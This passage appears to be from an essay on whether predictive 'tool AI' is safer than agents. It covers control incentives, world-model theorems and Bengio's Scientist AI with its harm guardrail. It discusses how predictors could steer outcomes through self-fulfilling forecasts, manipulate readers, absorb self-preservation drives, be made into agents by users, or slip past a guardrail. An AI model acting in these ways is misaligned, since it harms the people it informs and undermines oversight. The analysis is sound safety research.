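| What developers score | Main road | Back road | Best recommendation |
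|---|---|---|---|
| Average journey time in minutes (lower is better) | 30 | 45 | main road |
| Average squared error of the estimate (lower is better) | 100 | 0 | back road |

If the developers score the app on how accurately it estimates the journey the driver actually makes, its best policy is to send everyone along the slower road, because that journey is easier to predict. The app never drives a car, and its objective refers only to accuracy. Scoring it on journey time would also give it a control incentive on the driver's route, but a desirable one. To remove the incentive, the developers could score its estimates for both roads against the journeys of people who don't use the app.

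Karnofsky's critics replied that a tool sounds safe only until someone tries to write down its objective precisely. The navigation app supports their claim, and so does the apparently harmless objective of leaving the user well informed. Suppose developers score a tutoring program on how closely a student's beliefs about her exam match the result. If the program convinces her that she will certainly fail, she may stop studying and fail, making her belief perfectly accurate. The program has a control incentive on her belief, which it needs to teach her anything. But her belief affects how hard she studies, so the program also has a control incentive on the exam result.

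Tools may still be safer than agents, but that depends on what the developers score and on what can affect the score after someone reads the output. A tool that fits Karnofsky's description exactly can have control incentives, and a program that acts can lack the harmful ones, as the robot did when its objective held the person's position fixed.

### Does steering need tracking?

Another objection to tool AI is that a system needs an accurate picture of the world to steer it well, so anyone who builds an excellent tracker has already built most of an agent. This objection applies even if the tracker has no control incentives.

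One often-cited result in its favour is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), which is supposed to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret such a policy as a model, but it could take the same action in every state.

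The published forecaster shows why a constant policy is a poor model. When q is 0.98, its best policy is to always forecast "run", which controls the outcome very effectively without using the indicator. Ward and colleagues' recommender, which can always show addictive content, doesn't need information about its user's tastes either. Steering a variable therefore doesn't always require tracking the variables that would otherwise determine it. But someone or something had to discover that depositors panic or that the content is addictive before the policy could be chosen for that reason.

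More recent theorems concern systems that have to succeed at many tasks. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt show that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it, however its developers trained it. Anyone with this model can use it to find good policies for any other objective defined on the same variables.

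Richens and colleagues vary the goals and leave the environment alone. In their setting, the environment moves from one state to another with probabilities that depend on the current state and the agent's action. A goal may require several steps in order, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent must achieve every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. They prove that an outsider who can see only the agent's choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

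√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose we want to know how often a stiff door opens when the agent pushes it. We could ask the agent to get the door open either at least k times in 100 pushes or fewer than k times, and have its first move commit it to one of the two. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. As we raise k, its choice switches at about the number of times the door tends to open, so we can estimate the probability from where the switch happens.

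If P is 0.5, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 on goals of up to 101 steps reveals the probability to within about 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of up to 5,001 steps reveals it to within about 0.03. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a lot about its environment if it maintains that failure rate on very long goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked on agents that failed completely at some goals, and its average error shrank as the agents managed longer goals.

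The paper's second theorem limits the objection. If every goal must be achieved immediately after the agent's first action, an optimal agent needn't have learned a model, and an outsider can recover nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. Systems that aim only at immediate results may therefore steer without the knowledge that would make them useful for long plans.

These results assume that the agent observes the whole state of its environment and that the environment's rules stay the same. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the results to agents that see only part of their environment. Richens and colleagues also stress that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning.

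The theorems show that steering the world implies tracking it, but a critic of tool AI needs the converse, that tracking implies steering. Richens and colleagues compare three problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a world model and a policy, and their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. A world model doesn't determine a policy without a goal.

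A goal is easy to add to a predictor. Suppose the predictor estimates what the temperature will be in an hour if the heater is on and if it is off. Every hour, a short program could get both estimates and choose the setting whose estimate is closer to 20 degrees. The program and the predictor together steer the temperature, although the predictor only supplies estimates, as a thermometer supplies readings in a thermostat.

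A tracker's usefulness for steering also depends on what it has learned. The sealed forecaster has no data on how depositors react to forecasts, so it can't supply the value of q to someone who wants to cause bank runs. Richens and colleagues show that even an agent that handles new goals perfectly needn't represent which of two variables affects the other within a single time step, whereas an agent that adapts to changes in its environment must. A tracker that has learned only correlations is therefore less useful for steering than one that can predict the effects of interventions, but it is also less useful for most honest purposes.

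Developers now build trackers to improve agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how the digital environments in which AI agents work will respond to their actions. It explores both keeping this model separate from the agent and combining prediction and action in one system. The paper argues that predicting the next state takes reasoning, knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, which agents need too.

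The objection is therefore right about capability, but it doesn't follow that a tracker will steer by itself. An excellent predictor makes it much easier for people to build a powerful agent. It would also help them check one, because they could use its predictions to see where a proposed action would lead. Whether a predictor is safer than an agent depends on who has access to it and what they connect it to, so analyzing its training objective can't settle the question.

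### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal for a tool is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It has two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, weighted by how plausible they are, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. The Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence, affect the world only by reporting probabilities, and have no goals.

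The Scientist AI may have response incentives but is meant to have no control incentives. An agent trained by reinforcement learning changes the world to increase its reward. The Scientist AI would improve its score only by changing its own internal parameters, because its training data and objective stay fixed. In a diagram of this training, no path runs from its answers through the world to the score. The system also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over several answers.

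Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one state of its environment to another, all else being equal. They say that a classifier trained on log likelihood, which rewards giving high probabilities to what actually happened, has no such preference, but a classifier that puts double weight on one class does. The bank example suggests that this criterion is both too broad and too narrow.

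In the rare-run case, a reading of 1 is right only 32% of the time, so the best sealed forecast is "no run". If the developers give three points for correctly forecasting a run and one for correctly forecasting no run, the best forecast becomes "run", with an expected score of 0.96 against 0.68. Although the new score favours runs over other outcomes, it only makes a sealed forecaster more cautious, like a smoke alarm whose makers consider a missed fire worse than a false alarm.

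Log likelihood, by contrast, is neutral between a run and no run, but it allows higher scores in more predictable worlds. In the original bank example, the best probability forecasts based on the indicator average about −0.29 on this score. They could average 0 if every run were certain or impossible, so the forecaster could raise its score by making banks more predictable. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might make the world more predictable. The protection against this comes from isolating the training objective, not from the neutrality of log likelihood.

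Even if a system is isolated during training, its answers can influence what they predict once people read them. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of a run, and depositors ignore any published probability below 50% but all withdraw if they see a higher one. Forecasts of 30% and 100% would both be accurate. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system in this position could in effect choose between self-fulfilling prophecies. One of their remedies is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, which leaves 30% as the only correct forecast. Scoring only withheld forecasts relies on the same idea. Another remedy is to have a second copy of the system estimate whether publishing the answer would do harm.

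Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the argument about training further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the predictor "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its predictions. The training must be consequence-invariant, which means that updates depend only on a fixed data set and prior assumptions. Nothing that happens after deployment may influence the predictor's parameters or the choice of its successor.

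The condition on successors is easy to break. Developers who deployed several disinterested predictors and kept the one with the best record would be selecting for influence, as with the bank forecasters. A company that kept the version its customers liked best would be selecting for influence on customers, and in both cases no single training run would look different.

They then prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor surrounded by safety checks can cause serious harm only if it underestimates that harm across many questions in a coordinated way. Such patterns are rare among the predictors that training might start from, and training does not reward them. If 20 separate underestimates were necessary and each had an independent 10% chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰.

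The safety argument depends heavily on how independent the errors are. A predictor that wrongly believes depositors ignore forecasts will underestimate the harm of every warning about every bank. The paper excludes honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, so it doesn't count this as a failure of its safety argument, even though depositors would still be harmed. The proof also relies on the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, which the paper supports with arguments about the size of the space of possible predictors.

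The safety check, or guardrail, estimates how much the system's answer would raise the log-odds of harm compared with staying silent, and blocks the answer if the increase exceeds a threshold. Suppose the bank's indicator reads 1 and the forecaster proposes to publish "run". With q at 0.98, the warning raises the odds of a run from about 4 to 1 to about 242 to 1, an increase of 4.1 in the log-odds. With q at 0.1, the increase is only 0.13. A threshold of 1 would block the warning only in the first case.

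The guardrail needs an accurate estimate of q, so it works only if the predictor tracks how people react to its own answers. The guardrail also depends on silence being a safe alternative. If the forecaster published "no run" on good days and nothing on bad ones, depositors would soon learn what silence meant. A missing forecast would then cause as much panic as a warning, so publishing the warning would add little harm by the guardrail's measure.

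The 2026 paper explicitly leaves open the use of the predictor inside an agent. It proposes putting any agency the system needs into separate code that people can inspect, and using the predictor to check what that code does. Its guarantees do not cover misuse by people. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. To prevent this, they propose combining the guardrail with laws and treaties.

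Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that the whole approach is also limited because causal diagrams cannot easily represent causal relationships that change over time. A diagram of a predictor in training can be correct when it is drawn and wrong a year later, when the predictor's answers have begun to shape its successor's training data. Developers who remove a control incentive therefore have to keep it removed after deployment, including when a new customer wants to connect the predictor to something.

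A predictor can produce text that looks like the work of an agent. A model trained to predict human writing has a response incentive on the writers' goals, because those goals help determine the next word. When the text is an attempt to persuade someone, the best prediction continues that attempt. The 2026 paper warns that models trained this way may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, without being rewarded for influencing readers.

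Bengio and colleagues propose to address this by changing what the predictor responds to. Before training, a separate process would label most text as a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date, and reserve plain statements of fact for things like measurements and proofs. The predictor could then estimate whether a claim is true separately from whether a person would make it. They set out the requirements for this process but don't provide a finished algorithm. Without one, a predictor with no control incentive on its readers could still write them a manipulative letter, because people have written such letters.
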